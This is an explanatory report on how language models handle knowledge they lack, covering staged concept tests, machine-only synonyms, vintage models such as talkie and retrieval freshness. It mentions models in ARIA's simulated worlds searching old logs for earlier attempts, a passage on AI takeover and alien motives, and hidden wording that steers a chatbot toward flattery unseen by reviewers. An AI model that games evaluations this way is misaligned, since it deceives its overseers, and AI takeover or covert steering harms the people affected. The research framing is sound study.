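A tester can find out what a model lacks by giving it first the missing fact, then a definition, and finally a few worked examples. After each, the tester asks a question whose answer follows from the new idea but doesn't appear in the supplied text. Asking "What does this word mean?" shows little, because the model can copy the answer.

| Answers become right after | The model probably lacked | What to try |
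|---|---|---|
| The fact | The fact | Retrieval, or a sentence in the prompt |
| A definition in familiar terms | The word | A glossary in the prompt |
| Worked examples | The concept, though it can use it once shown | Examples in the prompt, or further training |
| None of these | An earlier concept, or enough reasoning ability | Testing the ideas that this one depends on |

The term "machine-only synonym" is a good test case for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it dates from October 2025, and the model's training data ends in July 2025. The answers below are hypothetical examples of what to look for.

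Without help, the model might interpret "machine-only synonym" as a synonym that software has generated, which is a reasonable but incorrect reading of the phrase.

The tester can now tell the model that asking Gemma for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter, and that researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. The tester then describes a bank whose staff read every instruction given to its chatbot to make sure none tells it to flatter customers, and asks whether such an instruction could slip past them. A correct answer is that it could, because a word may affect the chatbot in a way no reader would guess, so the staff also need to compare its answers with and without the suspicious wording. For instance, asking Gemma for "unrivaled" answers closed 25% of the gap to the flattering training responses. If the model only advises the staff to look out for words like "praise",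 it has the fact about "lack" but has not applied it to the bank's problem.

The definition used in this test should avoid other new ideas. Hewitt and colleagues explain machine-only synonyms in terms of two such ideas, the model's descriptions of its new words and plug-in evaluation. A suitable definition could be "a word that people find unrelated to a certain kind of answer, but that reliably makes a model give that kind of answer". A tester could then ask whether "detailed" is a machine-only synonym for "long" if asking a model for detailed answers doesn't make them any longer. The correct answer is no, because people see a connection between the two words but the model's behaviour doesn't show one, which is the reverse of the definition. A model that has learned only that people and machines disagree about something may well answer yes. The case is real, since asking Gemma for "detailed"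 answers moved it slightly away from the long training responses.

The worked examples could be "unrivaled" for flattery and "nonfunctional" for refusals, with "concise" for brevity as one that doesn't qualify, and a reason given for each. The next question might be whether another company can rely on "lack" to shorten its own model's answers. The company should measure the effect first, because it depends on what each model learned, although it may carry over between models trained on similar text, as it did from Gemma to Gemini.

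One question per stage is too few, and a hard question might happen to fall at an early stage. It is better to write about a dozen questions and rotate them among the stages, starting a new conversation each time. A newer model trained on text about the concept should also be given the same questions. If it fails too, the questions are probably too hard. The older model should also go through the same stages with a similarly hard concept that its training covered, to check that it can reason at this level.

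The formula for the share of the gap closed also applies here, with b as the older model's unaided score and t as the newer model's score. Suppose the older model scores 20% unaided and the newer one scores 80%. If the older model reaches 25% with the fact, 50% with the definition and 74% with examples, it has closed about 8%, 50% and 90% of the gap. The fact barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the definition and the examples.

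If the examples don't help either, the tester should go back to the ideas the concept depends on and test each one in the same stages. With the 2007 model asked about a hard fork, the tester would start with the shared ledger. Researchers disagree about whether text in the context window can supply a whole chain of missing ideas, and some are testing this with vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date.

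### Rules written in old concepts

Developers and their customers also give models rules, and a rule relies on its author's concepts. Suppose a rule allows a company to keep recordings of employees who consented to them. Its author was thinking of files that play back what somebody said. Years later, a manager asks an assistant whether the company may keep a voice system that it built from an employee's recorded calls. The system can speak sentences that she never said. The assistant may weigh her consent against the company's interests sensibly without asking whether the system counts as a recording.

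AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) deals with this problem. It is an interview with a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly to new situations. The episode's examples are the concept of mass after one learns about special relativity, and the concept of a hot dog when applied to a new combination of sausage and bread. Physicists can test a revised concept of mass by experiment, but no experiment can show whether the new snack is a hot dog or whether the voice system is a recording, so people have to decide what they wanted the category for.

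Some alignment researchers claim that current language models are bad at recognizing when such a decision is needed. On their account, a person who meets a strange case notices that it doesn't fit the usual categories, works out which concepts apply, and then weighs them. Language models can do the weighing, since their training data includes a great deal of moral argument. But they tend to use the categories in the description they receive, so they weigh the wrong concepts when those categories don't fit. More training examples would fix the cases people had already spotted, but wouldn't teach a model to recognize the next one. Misapplying a value may also never produce a visible failure, whereas a wrong prediction eventually does.

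This claim is hard to test fairly, because a description contains only what its writer chose to include. If the manager had mentioned only "a recording", a human lawyer would probably have missed the problem too. The staged procedure helps because a tester can add the fact that the system speaks new sentences and ask again. If the assistant now questions whether the employee's consent covers this, it lacked a fact. If it repeats that she consented to being recorded, it has the fact and is still applying the old concept.

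In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that models will probably generalise in strange ways, but denies that this is enough to make them catastrophic. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will acquire alien motives and that superintelligent ones would therefore take over and create a world that is worthless to people. Carlsmith objects that a system can behave oddly on some conceivable inputs but not on those it will actually meet, and that even if it does behave oddly on those, it needn't try to seize power.

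Carlsmith draws an analogy with image classifiers, which make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them. Their concept of a cat is evidently not quite the human one, but they can still be reliable on new photographs of cats. He makes the same point about honesty. Two people may disagree over whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and still both be honest in everyday life. An AI system with a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty", might likewise behave honestly in the cases that matter, although its behaviour would be harder to predict.

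How accurate a concept must be depends on how the system uses it. Recognising a cat in a new photograph requires a less accurate concept than creating the most catlike image possible, because a search for the extreme case will expose any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith thinks that rules against dangerous behaviour should work more like recognition, with the system rejecting actions that break the rule and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

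The analogy is weaker for cases like the voice system. A cat in an unusual photograph is still a cat, and a tester can look up the right label. But people may not yet agree on what consent to a recording should cover once a company can build a voice from it, so there may be no right answer to test against. Carlsmith grants in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people will have to extend their concepts and practices in a world transformed by AI, probably with AI's help.

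Carlsmith's argument and the pessimistic claim about noticing could therefore both be right, because an assistant that wrongly approves the voice system does harm the employee, but the harm is far short of a catastrophe. His argument is also only somewhat reassuring about much more powerful systems. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse opportunities for power. He also lists a kind of conceptual gap as a possible problem, where a system changes its basic picture of the world and its old concept of lying no longer applies in the same way.

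Carlsmith distinguishes between giving a system new inputs and giving it new capabilities. If its capabilities stay fixed, people can test it thoroughly in safe conditions before it receives riskier inputs, and the system they tested is the one they deploy. If it also becomes more capable, the earlier tests are less informative, because it may now reason about familiar cases differently. He hopes developers can limit capability increases to times when a system has no dangerous options, and then test it again before giving it more freedom.

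If an assistant's weights stay fixed and nobody gives it new tools, the changes it faces are mostly new inputs. Replacing it with a newer model usually changes its capabilities as well as its knowledge, so the developer should then rerun the tests of old rules on new cases, including the tests that the previous model passed.

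## Whether a model can learn a new concept from its prompt

Putting an explanation in the context window takes far less compute than training, and it is often enough to teach a model a single new idea. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn a whole subject this way when most of the subject's ideas depend on other new ideas.

### A model that has never met linear algebra

Some alignment researchers think a model can't learn a new concept from its prompt. Their argument, which one of them set out in detail in March 2026, distinguishes information from knowledge. A person can look up information, but knowledge also includes the concepts needed to use it. For example, a Stone Age hunter with a searchable library on lasers still couldn't design a laser rangefinder. A page on eye safety might give the permitted energy for a pulsed beam of a certain width, but he wouldn't know what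 a laser, a pulse or a beam is, and the pages explaining those terms would use more words he doesn't know. He would need years of study before the library became useful to him. On this view, longer context windows and better note-taking systems stop a model from losing track of information, but they don't give it new knowledge.

In the sceptics' main thought experiment, a developer removes all linear algebra from the training text, including everything that builds on it, and trains a model on the rest. Someone then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. The sceptics predicted that the model would fail, but at the time they knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

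Linear algebra suits the argument because its concepts depend so heavily on one another. A matrix is easy to explain as a rectangular table of numbers, but the rule for multiplying two matrices looks arbitrary until one sees a matrix as a way of transforming vectors. An eigenvector is a vector that such a transformation stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. A typical sentence from the middle of a textbook relates one of these concepts to another, so it means very little to a reader who understands neither.

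The sceptics also cite two pieces of indirect evidence, though both have other explanations. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which seems odd if models can learn new subjects from a prompt. But training a model once on a subject may be cheaper than including a textbook in every prompt, even if the prompt works just as well. Models also tend to struggle with large private codebases, which have many interrelated quirks that appear nowhere on the internet. But new human employees find these codebases hard too.

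### Serial depth

The argument is incomplete without a reason why the model can't work through the textbook slowly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token, each layer combines a long list of numbers with the lists for earlier tokens and passes the result to the layer above. One trip up the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces probabilities for the next token. Within the stack, information only moves upwards, so what layer 7 computes for the 12th token can influence the 72nd token only at layer 8 or above.

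If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a forward pass can therefore fit in only about as many steps as there are layers. This limit is the serial depth of the pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise it, because the extra tokens add work that the layers do side by side. Generating text does raise it, since the model runs a new pass for every token and each token it has written enters at the bottom of the stack. With D layers and T generated tokens,

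$$\text{steps in one pass} \approx D \qquad\qquad \text{steps while writing } T \text{ tokens} \approx T \times D$$

A model with 40 layers can carry out about 40 dependent steps in one pass and, in principle, 20,000 while it writes 500 tokens. However, only the chosen token returns from the top layer to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, whereas the top layer works with thousands of numbers.

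For many problems, the text a model writes is enough to carry its work from one pass to the next. A model adding a long column of figures can write "347 so far" and continue from there on the next pass, because it already has the concept of a running total. Sceptics think a new concept is different, because a note about it would be made of ideas the model lacks.

A model trained on linear algebra can recognise "eigenvector" quickly, because its weights already contain a representation of the concept. The model in the thought experiment has to build one from the text, and it can't get far with eigenvectors until it can represent matrices. Suppose that each new concept takes five layers. A 40-layer model could then build a chain of at most eight concepts, however many textbooks it was given. If each concept took only two layers, the chain could be 20 long. The argument depends heavily on the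 number of layers per concept, which the sceptics don't estimate. In either case, a model from 2007 could probably build the few concepts it would need to understand a hard fork.

The sceptics say that the model processes the textbook from scratch on every pass. The software does store intermediate results, called cached activations, for the tokens the model has read, and reuses them. But it computes the results for page 1 before the model reaches page 2, and never updates them. A student who has finished the chapter on eigenvectors can return to the definition of a matrix and see more in it, because weeks of study have changed her brain. Her notes are useful to her for the same reason. If she could send them back to herself at the start of the course, they would help her about as much as another textbook.

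### Notes, cached activations and practice

Critics of the argument accept the limit on a single pass but think that a model could get around it by writing. Suppose the upper layers work out that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors. The model can write a short explanation of this in terms it already has. The next passes process that explanation in their lower layers, and the cached activations at its final full stop might then represent "matrix" in a layer low enough for other concepts to build on. The cache would then serve the same purpose as the changes to the student's brain.

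It is uncertain how well this could work. The cached results in the lower layers have had little processing, and in later passes the lower layers cannot use the richer results from higher layers. The critics agree, but they are betting that a good enough explanation needs only a few layers to process.

The sceptics reply that notes are just more text. Adding them to the textbook makes a longer textbook, and the original already contains the clearest explanation of a matrix that its writers could think of. If no text could get the model to understand eigenvectors in one pass, then notes written by the model couldn't either.

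Textbook authors write for people, though, and the best explanation for a transformer may be different. Hewitt and colleagues found machine-only synonyms, such as "lack" for brevity, which show that wording can affect a model in ways no human author would think of. Developers could use reinforcement learning to search for explanations that suit a model, by having it study unfamiliar subjects and rewarding it for solving problems in them. The model might learn to write several explanations of the same idea, choose analogies that suit it, and try another explanation when one hasn't helped. The critics admit that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

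Success on long tasks doesn't prove that a model can learn a new concept from its prompt. Models can do programming jobs that take a person a full working day, including the time spent getting to know the code. The sceptics argue that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do such a job by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything new.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether any prompt could let a frozen model use a deep subject that was absent from its training data. The sceptics are confident that no such prompt exists. The critics think it plausible that one exists for some near-future model. The depth limit alone can't settle this, because it caps the number of steps but doesn't determine how many the best explanation would need.

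### Imitation and architecture

The sceptics have a related argument about imitation, which is what pretraining teaches. They imagine a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million steps. A transformer learns to predict the program's moves, then plays the game itself with its weights frozen. The transformer may well copy how the program played at some stage of its training. The sceptics doubt that it would keep improving beyond anything it had seen, because it would have to do in its activations what the program did by changing its weights.

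The sceptics' argument, however, is about the transformer's architecture rather than imitation. They say an ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program as an explanation of the moves would succeed, because it would find the learning program itself. A transformer fails, they argue, because a forward pass can't represent that program running for millions of steps. Their argument applies just as much to a transformer trained by reinforcement learning, but less to other architectures. A network that carried an enormous memory from one token to the next could in principle imitate a learning program, though the sceptics doubt that anyone could train one to do so in practice.

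A weaker claim is that a model pretrained to imitate human writing may get little practice at learning a deep subject, because people mostly publish their conclusions and seldom record how their concepts changed along the way. Reinforcement learning could supply some of that practice. But the sceptics expect that their model would fail even with the working notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of matrices, in its context window, so they don't think the missing records are the problem.

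Experiments that train a transformer to imitate another network, its teacher, as the teacher learns are easy to misread. A transformer that quickly beats the teacher's early scores may only have copied the teacher's final strategy. Similarly, someone who watches a friend find the way out of a maze after 20 wrong turns can walk straight out, but may be no better at solving other mazes. A more informative test would cut off the training data while the teacher was still improving, then check whether the transformer exceeds the best score in that data.

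### talkie, a model from 1930

Vintage models come fairly close to the linear algebra experiment, because whole fields are missing from their training text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is no substitute, because this doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

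A test of how well talkie anticipates the future measured its surprise, in bits per byte, at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Surprise increased for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cutoff is largely real. The test is weak evidence about missing concepts, because a model can predict familiar words easily and still misread them.

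Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. So if talkie fails to learn something from its prompt, poor English is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

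Levine and colleagues ran their most relevant test on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts at each task, and counted the tasks it solved at least once. They tested pairs of vintage and modern models trained with increasing amounts of computation. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

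All the vintage models' correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small edits of an example. In one task, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions, which may be right, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A model that succeeds on only 1% of its attempts will solve a task at least once with probability

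$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

and changing one sign is a fairly likely edit to stumble on.

The results fit both views. The sceptics would expect a model without the concepts of programming to manage only shallow edits, while the critics can point to the improvement with scale. The test also gave the models examples without any explanation of Python, though a textbook would not have fit in talkie's context window anyway. The model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, for a converted copy of the model, lists a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for three or four pages of a book.

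### Leaks and scanning errors

Some later text did get into talkie's training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly names Franklin Roosevelt and lists some of his New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model made for studying knowledge cutoffs, instead dated books by having a language model classify them by period.

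Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. When talkie was trained as an assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in its practice conversations. An earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process. A test of new concepts should therefore use the base model.

Scanning errors have the opposite effect and make a vintage model look less capable than its architecture allows. All of talkie's text comes from paper, and ordinary scanning software garbles much of it. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on such scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%. Newer software that uses AI to read the page is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

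So talkie could succeed because a few pages about computing leaked into its training text, or fail because that text was garbled. Comparing it with its modern twin doesn't separate these possibilities, because the two models' training texts differ in quality and subject matter as well as in date.

### TypewriterLM, a missing successor and later physics

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to prevent leaks. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They built its tokenizer from the same text, so its vocabulary also came from that period. In post-training, they limited the example answers to words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

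Several models were tested on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, dated between 1700 and 2025. Events after their cutoffs were more surprising to the vintage models, whereas events from all periods were about equally surprising to Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. This makes it unlikely that the later events were just harder to predict.

Luo and colleagues also compared vintage and modern models on standard tests. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

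| Model | Training text up to | Weights | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

These tests use modern language and science, which somewhat favours modern models. Even so, talkie is only modestly ahead of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Learning new tasks from a prompt became prominent only with GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, so talkie may be too weak to show what a transformer can learn this way.

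A stronger vintage model would therefore be valuable. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a later model at the level of GPT-3.5. The GPT-3-level model had apparently not come out by September, when Yakura and colleagues described the 13-billion-weight talkie as "currently one of the largest" of its kind.

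*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, also used that version in September. Talkie's base version came first in every category when the benchmark compared the probabilities that models gave to candidate answers, since it models the period's language well. But on a set of knowledge questions, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6, far behind Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 98.2. A failure by talkie is therefore weak evidence about what a current model could learn from a prompt.

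People have also proposed testing whether a vintage model could make later scientific discoveries on its own. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest trying this with inventions and discoveries made after talkie's cutoff, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no results. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test of AI.

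These tests are much harder than the linear algebra one because they require a model to come up with new concepts, as Einstein did, rather than understand someone else's from a textbook. Some researchers doubt that a language model could have found Einstein's starting assumptions, but think a modern one could plausibly work out their consequences. A model that failed to reinvent relativity might therefore still learn it from a good explanation.

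### An experiment that could decide the dispute

The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, both capable and modern, with context windows large enough for a textbook. One would be trained on web text without linear algebra and the other on text that includes it. The filter would also have to remove a lot of physics, statistics and computer science, because they all use matrices. To keep the comparison fair, the developer could remove a similar amount of unrelated technical material from the second model's training text.

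Both models would answer new problems, sorted by how many linear algebra concepts each one chains together. The model without the subject would try them under several conditions:

| Condition | The sceptics would expect | The critics would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, immediate answer | Failure on all but the shortest chains | Failure on long chains |
| Textbook and unlimited notes | Little improvement | A large improvement, at least after practice on other subjects |
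| Further training on many linear algebra texts | A large improvement | A large improvement |

Suppose the model solves 10% of the problems unaided and the twin solves 70%. If the textbook and notes raise the model's score to 55%, they have closed three quarters of the gap. The sceptics would have trouble explaining that result, but a score of 15% would support their view.

The number of layers is worth varying too. If depth is the obstacle, a model with 80 layers should handle chains about twice as long as one with 40 when both have to answer immediately. If the extra layers make no difference, the problem is probably what the model learned in training, and practice might fix it.

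The researchers should also test the critics' claim about the notes. They could give the notes, without the textbook, to a new copy of the model. If that copy can solve the problems, the notes contain the concepts. They could also give another copy the textbook with notes of the same length on a different subject, to measure how much of the improvement comes from having more text to process.

If the model learned linear algebra from its prompt, that would refute the sceptics' claim that no possible text could teach it, provided that no linear algebra had leaked into the training text. A failure would be less conclusive, because the experiment would have tried only a few texts. Researchers could make a failure more convincing by having a model that knows linear algebra write thousands of explanations and keeping the most helpful ones. They could also use reinforcement learning beforehand to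 train the model being tested to study other unfamiliar subjects.

A small version of this test is already possible. The model card *talkie web 13b base hf* accompanies a downloadable copy of talkie's modern twin, so anyone could give both models a three-page lesson on Turing machines, the imaginary computers in Turing's 1936 paper. The lesson could start with a tape and a table of rules and build up to a machine that imitates any other machine, with questions at each stage. The results would show where talkie starts to answer incorrectly, though only for a fairly weak model and a short chain of concepts.

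Researchers can also test current models on invented material. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, has put models in simulated worlds and had them work out the hidden rules by experiment. A model can't have read about newly invented rules, but a designer may well build them from familiar ideas, in which case the model has to discover facts rather than learn new concepts. Keeping the answers hidden can also be difficult. In ARIA's early runs, models that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes searched them for previous attempts instead of experimenting.

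## Supplying new information through search and retrieval

A model can learn from its prompt only if the right text is there. Retrieval adds that text automatically by searching an index of documents when a question arrives. How current the answers are then depends mostly on the documents.

### From a published page to an answer

Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. If a user asks who runs PayPal, a model whose training text ends in mid-February will still name his predecessor, Alex Chriss.

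A search system does most of its work before a user asks a question. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links, has to visit a page that mentions the new chief executive. The crawler should record when the page appeared, when it last changed and when it was fetched, because a page fetched yesterday may describe the company as it was in 2024.

An indexing program then cuts the page into passages. It usually stores the words in each passage and also an embedding of the whole passage, with numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. When a query q arrives, the program computes an embedding for it too and compares it with the embedding of each passage d:

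$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It doesn't account for time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the time limit is almost equally similar to both versions, so the search can't identify the one in force.

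The model, or a separate program, also has to turn the user's question into a query. "PayPal CEO August 2026" is a better query than one containing "Alex Chriss", because the pages that best match his name mostly date from his time in the job. Many systems then reorder the search results with a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each result. The program places the top results in the context window, often only as titles and short snippets, and the model either answers from those or requests a full page.

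Every step can add delay. The figures below are hypothetical, except the last day's delay for the company page, which is within the range researchers have measured.

| Step | News article | Company's leadership page |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the change | 10 minutes | 2 days |
| The crawler visits | 30 minutes | 7 days |
| The program indexes the page | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The search service replaces its old copy | None, as the article is new | 1 day |
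| The model searches, reads and answers | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 51 minutes | About 10 days |

Neither total includes the model's cutoff, so a newer model wouldn't make the answers here any fresher. Crawling more often, or using a source that reports changes sooner, would help a lot.

### Old copies

*OwlerLite* (2026), a retrieval system for web browsers, counts a page as fresh if the indexed version matches the latest one its crawler has seen and the page's meaning hasn't changed since. The crawler most often revisits pages whose meaning changes frequently. If an index is updated too rarely, any model that relies on it will give outdated answers. *SourceBench* (2026), which grades the web sources behind AI answers, suggests that infrequent re-indexing is the likely reason one system had the lowest freshness score.

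Search services also keep copies of pages they have opened. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured this by running their own websites, planting unguessable codes in the pages and asking AI services for a different code each time. If a service gave the right code without sending a new request to the website, it must have reused a stored copy of the page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's questions from pages fetched for another, and largely ignored the websites' instructions about how long to keep a copy. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. The services also stored failures, so a page that was briefly broken could stay out of answers after its owner repaired it.

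How much a day's delay matters depends on the subject. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates a half-life h for several kinds of content, the time after which half of the stored copies are out of date. If changes arrive at a steady average rate, the chance that a copy of age t is out of date is

$$1-2^{-t/h}$$

The half-life is 15 hours for financial and other news and 16 days for facts about companies and policies. A day-old copy is therefore out of date about 67% of the time for news and 4% of the time for company facts. The half-life for historical facts and definitions is only 22 days, presumably because people edit the pages even though the facts don't change.

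### Deciding whether to search

Some systems search before every answer, while others let the model decide whether to search. In the latter, the application's instructions describe a search tool, and the model can write a search request in an agreed format instead of an answer. The program then runs the search, adds the results to the context window and lets the model continue. The decision to search is therefore a prediction like any other, shaped by post-training. A word like "currently" makes a search more likely, and uncertainty about the answer probably does too.

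The model can easily get this wrong. It has no access to today's date unless the application supplies it, and many models give the wrong date for their own cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models may also fail to recognize that a question depends on time, as with their question about lead in factory workers' blood.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a benchmark that tests a related decision, whether a model should repeat an earlier lookup. The model looks something up, some time passes, and the user asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it were still correct. The model should look again for a share price after an hour, but not for a published specification. The benchmark has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, each with a short, a medium and a long pause. At least five people judged whether the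 model should use a tool or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges were confident.

Each model's score was the average of two rates: how often it used a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always searches would score 50%, as would guessing. Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models used the tool more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted them to. They also used it more in longer conversations, so they may have been responding to the number of turns rather than the time elapsed.

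A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. More detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others. Further training on TicToc's conversations greatly improved several small models, so the low scores may reflect a lack of relevant training more than an inability to reason about time. Timestamps appeared in the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 models less than 4% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and TicToc doesn't test whether a model detects that a fact may have changed since its training.

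The latest version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), with results from August 2026, tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions about roles and offices. Every answer had changed after the models' cutoffs, and the wording made clear that the question was about the present. The models searched for 87.5–93.9% of the questions and got none of the others right. Overall accuracy was only 61–71%, so most errors came after a search. Badly worded queries and poor or outdated sources each caused roughly 40–50% of these errors.

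A much simpler system did better, raising accuracy to 85–91%. It ran a Google search for every question, had the same model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and answered from the summary. The test favours such a system, because Kale chose questions that a standard search would answer in the first result or two. Still, if a product mostly gets simple questions about current facts, it may be better to search every time than to let the model decide whether to search.

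Searching every time can make answers to other questions worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly decline an unanswerable question without search but, when given search, use it and attempt an answer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a small experiment on estimating statistics in which web search increased a Claude Sonnet model's typical error by 140%. On *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, one model described the phases of clinical trials correctly without search but left them out with it.

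### Old and new documents in conflict

When a fact changes, the old pages usually stay online. They often outnumber the new ones and may discuss the subject at greater length. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested re-rankers on this problem. Each query asked for the latest state of something, such as a football club's head coach. The re-ranker had to find the one passage with the current answer among 50 others, which came from old versions of Wikipedia pages or from parts of the current page that didn't answer the question.

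A re-ranker would score 100 if the right passage always came first and 50 if it always came second. The 19 re-rankers scored between 24 and 66 on queries containing words like "most recent". One based on GPT-4o put the right passage in the top five 99% of the time but scored only 49.5. If the system gives the model the top five passages, the model can still find the answer there. For nearly all the re-rankers, more than 85% of the wrong passages placed above the right one were out of date, though this partly depends on how many of the 50 passages were outdated.

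Simply favouring newer documents isn't a good solution. TempRALM, which takes dates into account, raised the score on questions about changing facts from 62 to 78 but cut the score on other questions from 61 to 40. Where the publisher keeps proper records, a better approach is to store which version of a document replaces which. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a system that did this and answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

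The model may still receive both versions after ranking, so conflicts remain. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with 144 difficult questions. When a model failed, they checked whether its search had found the necessary evidence. They then gave it only the right documents and, if it succeeded, put the other documents back. The most common problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was that other documents misled them even when they also had the right ones.

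This seems to contradict Kale, who blamed queries and sources for most errors. But each of Kale's questions could be answered with one simple fact, so a model had little left to do once it found the right page. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions required combining facts from several pages.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues fixed the documents and varied the distractions. GPT-5.4-mini scored:

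| Documents in the context window | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 70.8% |
| With outdated ones | 64.6% |
| With outdated and off-target ones | 55.6% |
| With false ones as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated documents did less damage than off-target ones, which are accurate and recent but answer a slightly different question. For example, a page from 2026 says that Taylor Swift has won Album of the Year more often than any other artist. Sound engineers also receive the award, and some have won it more often than she has, so a model that trusts the newest page will be wrong about who has won it most often overall.

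The models relied heavily on documents' dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and false ones lowered it by 23.6. A wrongly dated document in the index can therefore do more harm than a missing one. Having a model judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when false documents were included and web addresses were visible, but the same step made a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, much worse.

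### When the model keeps its old answer

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive was accurate. They asked on 8 August 2026, five months after Lores took over, when even the slowest route in the table above would have delivered the news. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the site.

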